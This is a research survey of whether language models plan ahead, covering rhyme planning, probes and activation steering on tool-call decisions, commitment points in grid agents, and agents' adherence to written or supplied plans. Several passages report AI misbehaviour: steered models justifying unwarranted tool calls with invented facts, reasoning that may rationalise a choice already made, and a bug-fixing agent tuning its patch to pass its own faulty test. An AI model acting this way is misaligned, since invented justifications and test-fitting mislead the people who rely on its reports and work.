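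Ma and Rui first found that, in the largest model of each family (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the words that followed it. They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one case, they copied activations from a line ending in "fear" into a run where the line ended in "fright", and the model ended the couplet with "appear". The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

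| Model | Patched at the last word of line 1 | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads transfer most of this information. In the other large models, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but the models still rely on the last word for it. These rates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is very large, and a separate steering experiment by Ma and Rui gave the same pattern.

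Maar and colleagues found this pattern too. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui also singled out Gemma 3 27B, and they didn't test Gemma 2 9B. So the choice of models explains little of the disagreement, which comes mainly from what each team counts as evidence of a plan.

An intervention at the last word of the first line may change a plan, or it may only change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that did not choose a rhyme until the final word of the second line would respond the same way. An intervention that works at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved information about the rhyme there.

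But a model could plan with the rhyme without moving it, by leaving it at the last word and using it throughout the second line. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their test covers forward planning but not whether the rhyme shaped the rest of the line. The fill-in test is therefore the best evidence for planning in all 23 models, because it measures the wording of the line itself.

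That test's result conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet result, since both studies include Qwen-3 models. Part of the reason is probably that the fill-in test is more sensitive. It removes the first line, so even a slight bias in the wording can push the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while they tested, which could have hidden a small effect.

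The fill-in test may also overstate planning, because words that rhyme sometimes share a subject, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. A first line ending in "night" could lead to a second line about the stars, and "light" would be a natural last word for it even if the model had not planned the rhyme. Repeating the test with rhyming words of unrelated meaning would show how much of the score comes from shared subjects. Until then, the claim that small models plan their rhymes backward seems plausible, but "universal" seems too strong a word for it.

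The open models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", they changed the chance of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that larger models may plan for a specific word.

### Unspoken words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides some evidence about a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built a tool that lists the words a model's current activations make it more likely to produce, now or later. They calculated this effect by averaging over a thousand prompts. While the model counted to five, the tool listed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

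When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model struggled with more complex internal reasoning but still wrote fluently. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, it also used correct grammar and recalled simple facts.

So Sonnet 4.5 holds words it isn't writing, in a form that its later calculations use. A planner would need something like this. But the model never wrote "halfway", so being inclined to say a word is different from planning to say it. These findings therefore don't meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition. They make it more plausible that a stronger model could store a rhyme in advance, but add little evidence that it does. If the model's grammar stays intact when these representations are suppressed, its choice of "an" before "accountant" may not depend on them.

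### From one word to many actions

In Haiku, the planned rhyme influences the words that lead to it, but the experiments don't establish that the model has worked out those words in advance. "Rabbit" may only affect each word choice as the model reaches it, without any stored sequence running from "His" to "starving". The Sokoban network stores much more, with a direction for each square along a route. An agent that has to edit four files in the right order would need something closer to that, because it can know the result it wants without knowing which file to change first.

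There is also little evidence on whether these plans persist. In the closest thing to a test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article, such as "a" where the expected word was "accountant". The best models still produced the expected word 30% to 40% of the time. In the counting task, the 14B and 32B models, which plan better than the smaller ones, often gave up the correct number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. After an incorrect "is", they tended to write "1" to match the verb, while the smaller models kept the right number and broke the grammar.

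These models also don't seem to have a general planning ability that carries over to other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when a model answers questions. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. A model that prepares for a rhyme may therefore have no plan for its next several tool calls.

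The lack of long plans in small models is weak evidence about current agents, however, and the way models learn may be part of the reason. In basic training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan. They didn't test this directly, but they did compare Qwen-3 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistants were slightly worse at choosing "an" and much better at choosing "is".

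## When a reasoning model settles on its next action

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a chain of thought before they answer or act. An agent built on one usually works in a loop like ReAct's, with new reasoning before each action. An early choice of the next action and a plan for many actions need separate evidence, because an agent can have either without the other. For example, a travel-booking agent could settle on searching for flights before it writes any reasoning and still represent nothing about what it will do with the results. It could also work out a whole itinerary in its reasoning while it keeps changing which search to run first.

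### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simple choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool fits. The other set, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that match none of the available tools.

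The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before its reasoning and trained a probe on them to predict whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

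About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late probes agreed on more than 80% of decisions. When they disagreed, either the model had changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

The researchers tested whether this early signal affects the decision by steering the models with the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates for the strongest steering they tried, with 100 requests in each direction.

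| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions. So the direction they found influences tool use specifically.

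It is less clear that the models decide before they reason. The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so the steering could have changed the decision at any point. One of their results suggests that much of the effect passes through the reasoning. The strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call with reasoning on, but only 29% with it off. Removing the reasoning shouldn't halve the effect if the model had already decided before reasoning. A cleaner test would steer only at the last token before the reasoning.

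### What the request gives away

The early probe may be detecting features of the request instead of a decision. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so a probe that detects the empty tool list can predict that the model won't call one. The BFCL set takes requests that need a tool from one collection and requests that don't from another, and any difference in style between the collections would help the probe.

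The usual check is to train a second classifier on only the words of the request, much as the Sokoban study trained probes on the raw board. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include such a baseline in their main analysis. They do steer with an unrelated direction, which tests whether any disturbance might flip a decision, but this doesn't show how well the request alone predicts the decision.

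*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) includes a text-only baseline. In the study, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. A probe applied before the reasoning scored 0.664, and a classifier that used only the conversation's word frequencies scored 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the baseline, the probe's score would have looked like weak evidence of an early decision.

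The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The final score is hard to interpret because the model may have already written its conclusion by then, and the probe may be detecting that text. The earlier scores are more informative, although they come from 196 examples and only a few positions in the reasoning.

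The method can detect an early decision when there is one. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to choose immediately, without reasoning. A probe on the last token of its prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier.

They also found that the early probe looked better when tested across a mixture of sources than among conversations of the same kind. In that mixture, many of the "stay silent" cases came from ordinary dialogue, while the "speak" cases came from specially constructed scenarios. The two collections in the BFCL set could produce a similar effect.

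A text-only baseline guards only against obvious clues in the text. Word frequencies are a crude summary of a conversation, so a probe might beat them because the model represents the request better, even if it hasn't decided anything. And if a model picks its words without randomness, its prompt completely determines its decision, so a perfect text-only predictor would match any probe, no matter when the model decided.

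The two studies may not conflict much. The request often makes clear whether to call a tool, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes judgement, and Qwen3-8B does it poorly. A model could easily settle sooner when the answer is obvious. Even in their own task, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text-only baseline when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, so they don't treat the absence of an early decision as general.

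### Reasoning that defends a choice

In one of the tool-use examples, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it can't play songs. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards a tool call, it reasoned that the request was about playing music, concluded that the volume control was the way to do that, and set the volume to 100.

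The researchers had two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare normal and steered responses and sort the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, both judges chose the same category for 58 of the decisions that flipped towards a tool call. In 53 of them, the steered response supported the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

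For the same model and benchmark, the judges also agreed on 27 decisions that flipped away from a tool call, but in 18 of these the main change was longer, more hesitant reasoning. For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, the most common change was wavering between the two actions. So the finding that models rationalise a flipped decision applies mainly to unwarranted tool calls.

Even there, the result needs careful interpretation. A response that calls a tool when none fits almost has to invent something, so part of the result comes from the choice of cases. The steering was also active throughout the reasoning, so the model may have called the tool because of the support it invented, rather than inventing that support to justify a choice it had already made.

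In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) describes a case that requires no steering. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but in 210 runs the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Allowing the model up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning barely helped. In one run, the reasoning covered walking speed, the weather and effort, and came close to the question of where the car was, but did not pursue it.

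To test whether the model had settled on walking before it wrote its answer, Jo used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked the oracle whether the model would say walk or drive. Given activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 times on activations from unrelated text. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs where the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which long reasoning occasionally overrides.

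The unrelated text shows that the oracle isn't generally biased towards "walk". But the oracle is also built on Qwen3-8B, so if it can recover the car wash question from the activations, it may be answering that question the way Qwen3-8B usually does. That would also explain why it answers "walk" for runs that end in "drive". The oracle's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. When the activations covered the recommendation itself, the oracle was right in 11 of 16 cases with the closed question about walking or driving, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked openly what answer the model was going to give.

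### The commitment point

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's preferred action throughout its reasoning. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. At each step, the model was given the whole grid as text and told whether it held the key. It then wrote its reasoning and moved up, down, left or right.

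The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart. At each cut, they added text that forced an immediate answer, then recorded the probability of each move. The *commitment point* is the earliest cut after which the most probable move no longer changes. For example, suppose the most probable move at each of ten cuts is right, right, up, right, and then up at the remaining six. It changes three times, and the commitment point is the fifth cut.

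Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preference changed an average of 6.0 times before it. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence stating the final choice, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before that sentence. The median reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, so the model wrote a great deal after its preferred move had stopped changing.

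The model showed little sign of having decided before it reasoned. When the researchers forced an answer at the start, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. Most of that advantage seems to come from a habit of answering "right". The model gave its eventual move a starting probability of 0.66 when that move was "right", but 0.14 when it was "up" or "down".

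The commitment point came at 0.32 in the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts and at 0.60 in the longest quarter. If the model writes less about easy decisions, this would fit with it settling them sooner.

The model did different things in the two halves of its reasoning. Before the commitment point, 68% of its sentences described the grid and 25% worked on a solution. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on a solution. So the model often settles on a move before it has written out most of its solution. It may use the later text to defend that move, or to test a tentative choice that turns out to be right. The sentence labels came from gpt-oss-20b itself and were right about three-quarters of the time for these two categories.

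Researchers can't use the commitment point to distinguish between these, because they can only locate it in hindsight. A check that might have overturned the choice but didn't has no effect on the measurement. Some late checks evidently do change the outcome. After the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still changed at least once in 8.9% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues also looked for what causes the changes. At many points in 46 of the decisions, they asked the model six questions about its current situation: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer switching between right and wrong. Correcting mistakes about the immediate surroundings therefore explains few of the changes. The model may instead have been looking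 further along the route, which the six questions didn't cover.

### Rewriting the reasoning and editing the activations

A settled preference isn't necessarily a commitment, meaning a choice that resists reconsideration. To test what would change the model's preference, Okcu and colleagues paired the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. When they forced an answer, the model gave the move that went with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally chosen for that grid.

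The transplanted text may have worked by misinforming the model about its surroundings, since the text described a different position in the grid. Puzzlingly, transplanting only the first tenth of the reasoning had nearly the same effect, even though in ordinary runs the eventual move has an average probability of only 0.35 during that tenth.

The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence in which it seems to double-check the grid and declares its second choice correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Stronger preferences were harder to change, but not by much. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. However, the researchers forced an answer right after the added sentence, so the model could not look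 at the grid again and return to its earlier choice.

Changing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the full activations at those 12 tokens with activations from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

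Okcu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the activations are unused. The comparison with text is uneven, because their edits covered 12 tokens of a reasoning text that typically ran to well over a thousand, and the model could still read the rest. The probe at those tokens also measured how settled the model was, not which move it preferred. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who had more success, applied their steering throughout the response. The choice of move probably depends on information spread over the whole text, so a local edit leaves most of it intact.

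Mendi and Bent ran a useful control for experiments that alter a model's reasoning text. Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without real reasoning, this model tends to speak almost every time, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the format. They use the difference between the two results, about 13 percentage points, to estimate how much the content of the first half matters.

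In the grid experiments, anything the model decides lasts for only one move, because the agent sees no earlier states or actions and its reasoning isn't passed on to the next step. If it works out the entire route to the key and then moves one square, it has to work out the rest again. The commitment point therefore only describes how it reaches a single decision. The agent may still behave consistently, because it can tell from the grid and the key what remains to be done.

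### Decoding a whole route

An agent could still represent a route of several moves at one step, even if it has to rebuild that route at the next. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in gpt-oss-20b in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent had to reach a goal on fully visible grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

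The researchers took the activations at three tokens, either just before the model's reasoning about its first move or just after it. They then trained a small decoder network to predict the next ten moves from these activations all at once. Each predicted move therefore has to come from the activations. A decoder that predicted one move at a time could instead use its early guesses to fill in the rest, for example by continuing in a straight line.

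The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if every move up to a given point matched what the agent went on to do. With four possible moves, random guessing gets the first *N* moves right with probability 0.25 to the power *N*. The table shows results for the decoder that did best overall.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Random guessing | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
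| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 7.3% | under 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.0% | under 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | under 3.8% |

The decoder beat random guessing for at least seven moves. Activations from after the reasoning predicted the first four moves better than activations from before it, and the gain was large for the first move. From the fifth move on, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. If the decoder had predicted every move as accurately as it predicted the first one after reasoning, it would have got five in a row right about 13% of the time (0.665 to the fifth power). Arghal and colleagues interpret the change after reasoning as a shift from the wider environment and longer routes towards the immediate action.

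The 7.3% accuracy at five moves is about 75 times the rate of random guessing, but random guessing is a very weak baseline because sensible routes aren't random. A decoder that knew only that the goal was below and to the right could choose between "down" and "right" each time. On an open grid where the agent mixed the two evenly, it would predict all five moves correctly 3.1% of the time. Routes with long straight stretches would be easier to predict. In a test set of 300 routes, 7.3% is about 22 successes.

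The same activations contain a rough map. In a separate experiment, Arghal and colleagues decoded what was on each square and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. The map was about 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% after. A decoder that inferred a likely route from this map would also predict long routes better before reasoning than after, even if the model had planned nothing.

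The researchers partly anticipated this objection. They argue that larger decoders should do consistently better if the decoder is solving the maze itself, but a four-layer decoder didn't consistently beat a two-layer one. However, a larger decoder can also do worse because 3,000 routes are too few to train it well. A more direct control would give the decoder the grid without the activations, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban probes.

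The decoder could also miss a plan that exists. If the model has written a route in its reasoning, it can look the route up there, so it doesn't need to store it at the last few tokens. Later moves may therefore become harder to decode from those tokens only because the plan is now in the text.

There is no causal evidence about the routes either. Arghal and colleagues edited the model's activations to move the agent or the goal. This changed the model's choice of move only when they edited all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. They didn't insert a different route to see whether the agent would follow it, so the evidence is much weaker than for the Sokoban network, where changing the stored route changed the agent's path.

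Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which the agent sees only nearby squares until it explores, and this time they gave it a history of its past states and actions. gpt-oss-20b backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning focused on the next step from the current square and hardly ever mentioned past actions. Supplying the reasoning from earlier steps didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't walk into walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. The researchers observed this informally before dropping this version of the task, and newer models may do better. The observations suggest that an agent can have a record of its earlier steps and still choose each move without taking them into account.

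## Whether language-model agents follow the plans they write

A written plan stays available to the agent from one action to the next, unlike the routes of the grid agents in the last section. Researchers can also compare the written steps with a log of the agent's actions to check whether it follows the plan, without looking inside the model. Oota, Herrera and colleagues made this comparison for plans that agents write themselves (*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*), and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) made it for plans that the agent's designers supply (*From Plan to Action*).

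### A plan as text and a plan as a schedule

Oota and colleagues ran every task under three conditions:

1. The model works in a plain ReAct loop and declares no plan.
2. The model writes a plan, which then sits in the text that the same ReAct loop reads. Nothing forces the agent to follow it.
3. The model chooses a kind of plan, and a program runs an executor built for that kind, which hands out the steps in order.

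The model could choose from four kinds of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. With a *sequential* plan, the model can rewrite the remaining steps after completing each one. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, then divides those further until each part is a single action. In *search*, the model writes up to four plans and the system tries each one from a fresh start. A language model then picks the best without being told which attempts succeeded.

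The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates a home in text and has 134 tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems in real software. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest current systems.

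### How often agents keep to the written order

For the second condition, a rule-based checker compared each plan with the agent's actions. It counted the plan as followed only if every checkable step matched an action, in the written order. The agent could take extra actions between steps, such as looking on two countertops before finding the mug. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

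| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 53.3–91.7% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 62.4–73.3% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 33.3–47.9% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 65.9–84.5% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

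The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified is well below that range. The main text also describes WebArena's plans as shorter and more reliably followed than the paper's table shows. Some of the table's figures for long plans are based on very few cases.

Agents are bound to follow longer plans less often, because a single missed step makes the whole plan count as broken. An agent with a constant 80% chance of carrying out each step in its planned position would complete 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern, so they can be explained without assuming that the agent becomes more likely to miss a step as it goes on. The decline is steeper in ALFWorld, where Gemma followed 91.7% of its shortest plans but only 4.8% of those with six or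 seven steps. Longer plans were probably written for harder tasks, and the agents were limited to 24 actions, so some runs may have ended before the agent reached the last steps.

Oota and colleagues conclude that hierarchical plans are especially hard to follow in a plain loop. In ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49.4% of its sequential plans but only 0.8% of its hierarchical ones. However, the hierarchical plans averaged 10.0 steps, compared with 4.3 for the sequential plans, so length could explain most of the difference.

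The checker is also imprecise. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues reasonably point out that the checker disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. But this also means that it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan.

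In one example, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then look for a second pillow. The agent went to an armchair and reached for both pillows, took the first to the sofa, and then came back for the second. A strict judge could count this as a departure from the plan, while a lenient one could say the agent followed the plan after a false start. Longer plans also give the checker more chances to miss a match, which would exaggerate how much plan-following declines with length. It seems safe to conclude that these agents often depart from long plans, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

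### What an enforced plan controls

The program enforces only the order in which the model receives the steps. The model still chooses its own actions, because the executors for predefined, hierarchical and search plans present each step as a hint, which the model should ignore if the task needs something else. The perfect order in this condition results from the design, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table above.

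In ALFWorld, the models completed an average of 86% to 93% of the steps in a predefined plan. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's plans averaged 4.8 steps, of which it completed an average of 1.4, and it finished the plan in 1% of tasks. It still fixed about 37% of the bugs, so it evidently didn't need to finish a plan to fix a bug.

The four executors can also be used to compare an agent that never rewrites its plan with one that can rewrite it after each step. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

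| Model and benchmark | Predefined plan, never revised | Sequential plan, revised along the way |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ALFWorld | 0.556 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.6, ALFWorld | 0.550 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-4, ALFWorld | 0.515 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench Verified | 0.372 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3.6, SWE-bench Verified | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-4, SWE-bench Verified | 0.247 | 0.170 |

Revising the plan worked better than keeping it fixed in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in the other five. All three models did better with revision in ALFWorld, where an agent doesn't know where anything is until it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers blocked the agents from running tests, so an agent learned little about whether an edit had worked. Revising a plan without much new information may just give the model more chances to make it worse.

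This is only a conjecture, because the two executors differ in other ways. The sequential planner aimed for two to five steps, while the predefined planner could write up to eight. The predefined executor was also explicitly allowed to ignore a step, so it could improvise a good deal without changing the list.

### Where the gain from 0.48 to 0.92 comes from

The paper's main result is that enforcing the plan raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate in ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The 0.92 comes from search, which gets several attempts at each task. Oota and colleagues ran controls for the extra attempts, and comparing these with the other methods helps show where the gain comes from.

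| Method (DeepSeek-V4, ALFWorld) | Attempts per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 1 | 0.440 |
| ReAct with the plan as text | 1 | 0.480 |
| ReAct without a plan, judge picks one attempt | 3 | 0.526 |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 1 | 0.556 |
| ReAct without a plan, any success counts | 3 | 0.600 |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 1 | 0.633 |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 1 | 0.840 |
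| Search | about 3.3 | 0.918 |

Extra attempts explain only a small part of this model's gain from 0.480 to 0.918. Three ReAct runs with the same kind of judge reached 0.526, whereas a single attempt with hierarchical execution reached 0.840, more than four-fifths of the way to 0.918. With three attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, hierarchical execution reached 0.963, so search may have no advantage over it when both get several tries.

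Extra attempts account for more of search's gain on other benchmarks. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 scored 0.535 with plain ReAct and 0.796 with search, but three ReAct runs with a judge choosing among them scored 0.664, about half of that gain. On SWE-bench Verified, this method slightly outperformed search for both models tested. Search also requires resetting the environment for each candidate plan, which an agent can't do after it sends an email or pays for a flight.

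The reason hierarchical execution works so well in ALFWorld is less clear. Keeping the steps in order can't be the main reason, because the predefined executor does that too and scored only 0.556. Qwen3.6 scored 0.550 with the predefined executor and 0.540 with the plan as text. Gemma improved far more, from 0.153 with the plan as text to 0.515 with the predefined executor, but it had scored only 0.112 in the plain loop without a plan and may have had some other problem with that loop.

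The hierarchical executor breaks the work into single actions and makes many more model calls. It also shows the model the original task and its current place in the plan with each action it assigns. The experiment changes all of these at once, so any of them could be the cause.

Writing a plan and leaving it in the text did little on its own to improve task success. Compared with plain ReAct, it raised success in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six.

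### Plans that look good

Oota and colleagues also had a language model, Gemma-4-26B, rate DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. They gave it the goal, the available tools and the plan, but no record of what happened afterwards. DeepSeek's plans in the text-only condition scored 2.84 and led to success in 48% of tasks, while its search plans scored 2.53 and led to success in 91%. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on that task was never stronger than 0.181, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in success.

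This is better evidence about the ratings than about plans. Most averages were close to the maximum, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Search plans were also short phrases by design, so a judge looking for clear, complete steps would rate them lower. In ALFWorld, a sensible plan can also fail through bad luck, such as sending the agent to the wrong countertop. Still, any person or model that reads a plan before the agent starts faces a similar problem in judging how the run will go.

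The models showed no reliable ability to judge which kind of plan a task needed. The researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, which kept how often it chose each kind of plan but removed any fit to the task. The real choices did not reliably outperform the shuffled ones. Letting DeepSeek reason before it chose lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 0.721 to 0.656, but also showing it eight worked examples raised the rate to 0.812.

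### A standard plan for fixing bugs

Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. Its default instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The agents didn't write this plan, so the study is a poorer test of whether they follow their own plans. But because the researchers supplied the plan, they could change it and observe the effects.

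They used four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, and eight settings:

- the standard plan, no plan, and the standard plan repeated every five steps;
- the plan without reproduction, and the plan without validation;
- the plan with existing tests added at the start and end, and the plan with a final summary added;
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction.

Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three measures: how many of the plan's phases occur, how many first occur in the right order, and how few other phases appear. Suppose an agent reads the code, patches it and submits without any tests. It gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing. The cube root of 0.25 is 0.63, so an agent can skip half the plan and still score fairly high. Oota's checker would count a comparable run as a failure, so high scores here don't contradict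 the low rates in the earlier table.

Sorting actions into phases is much easier than matching free-form steps. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their agreement with each other and with the automatic labels was 0.99. But the sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run, and later actions may be harder to classify.

Liu and colleagues found that the models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small nearly always covered the four phases in order but added steps, mainly running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier bugs and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added steps but often skipped phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

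For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance with the plan was significantly higher in runs that fixed the bug. This correlation doesn't establish that following the plan helped, because a run that breaks down early will usually miss phases and fail. Removing the plan is a better test, and it lowered success for all four models. The drop was slight for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but substantial for DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 had followed the plan least. This suggests that a plan can help an agent that doesn't follow it faithfully.

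Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the standard four phases. GPT-5 mini did much the same but usually skipped reproducing the bug. The DeepSeek models tended to find the code, patch it and stop. Each model also fixed some bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs, which left 4 to 16 such cases per model. In the cases they examined, the agent with the plan had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the instruction, it went straight to a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the solution in training.

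### Why an incomplete plan did worse than none

The agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and fixed notably fewer of them than they did with no plan. Removing validation from the plan greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's success, whereas removing the whole plan reduced it only slightly. These models seem to treat the plan as complete, which makes them less likely to carry out a missing phase than if they had no plan.

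DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, but that drop is weak evidence for this explanation. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the system ended the run. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the researchers added a summary at the end, a change unrelated to fixing the bug. R1 seems to have reacted badly to changes in its instructions generally, whether or not they made the plan worse.

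A longer plan can also lower an agent's success. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded considerably less often when the plan included running the project's existing tests first, which is ordinarily good practice. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output distracted the model with problems in the test set-up. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests unprompted, were barely affected.

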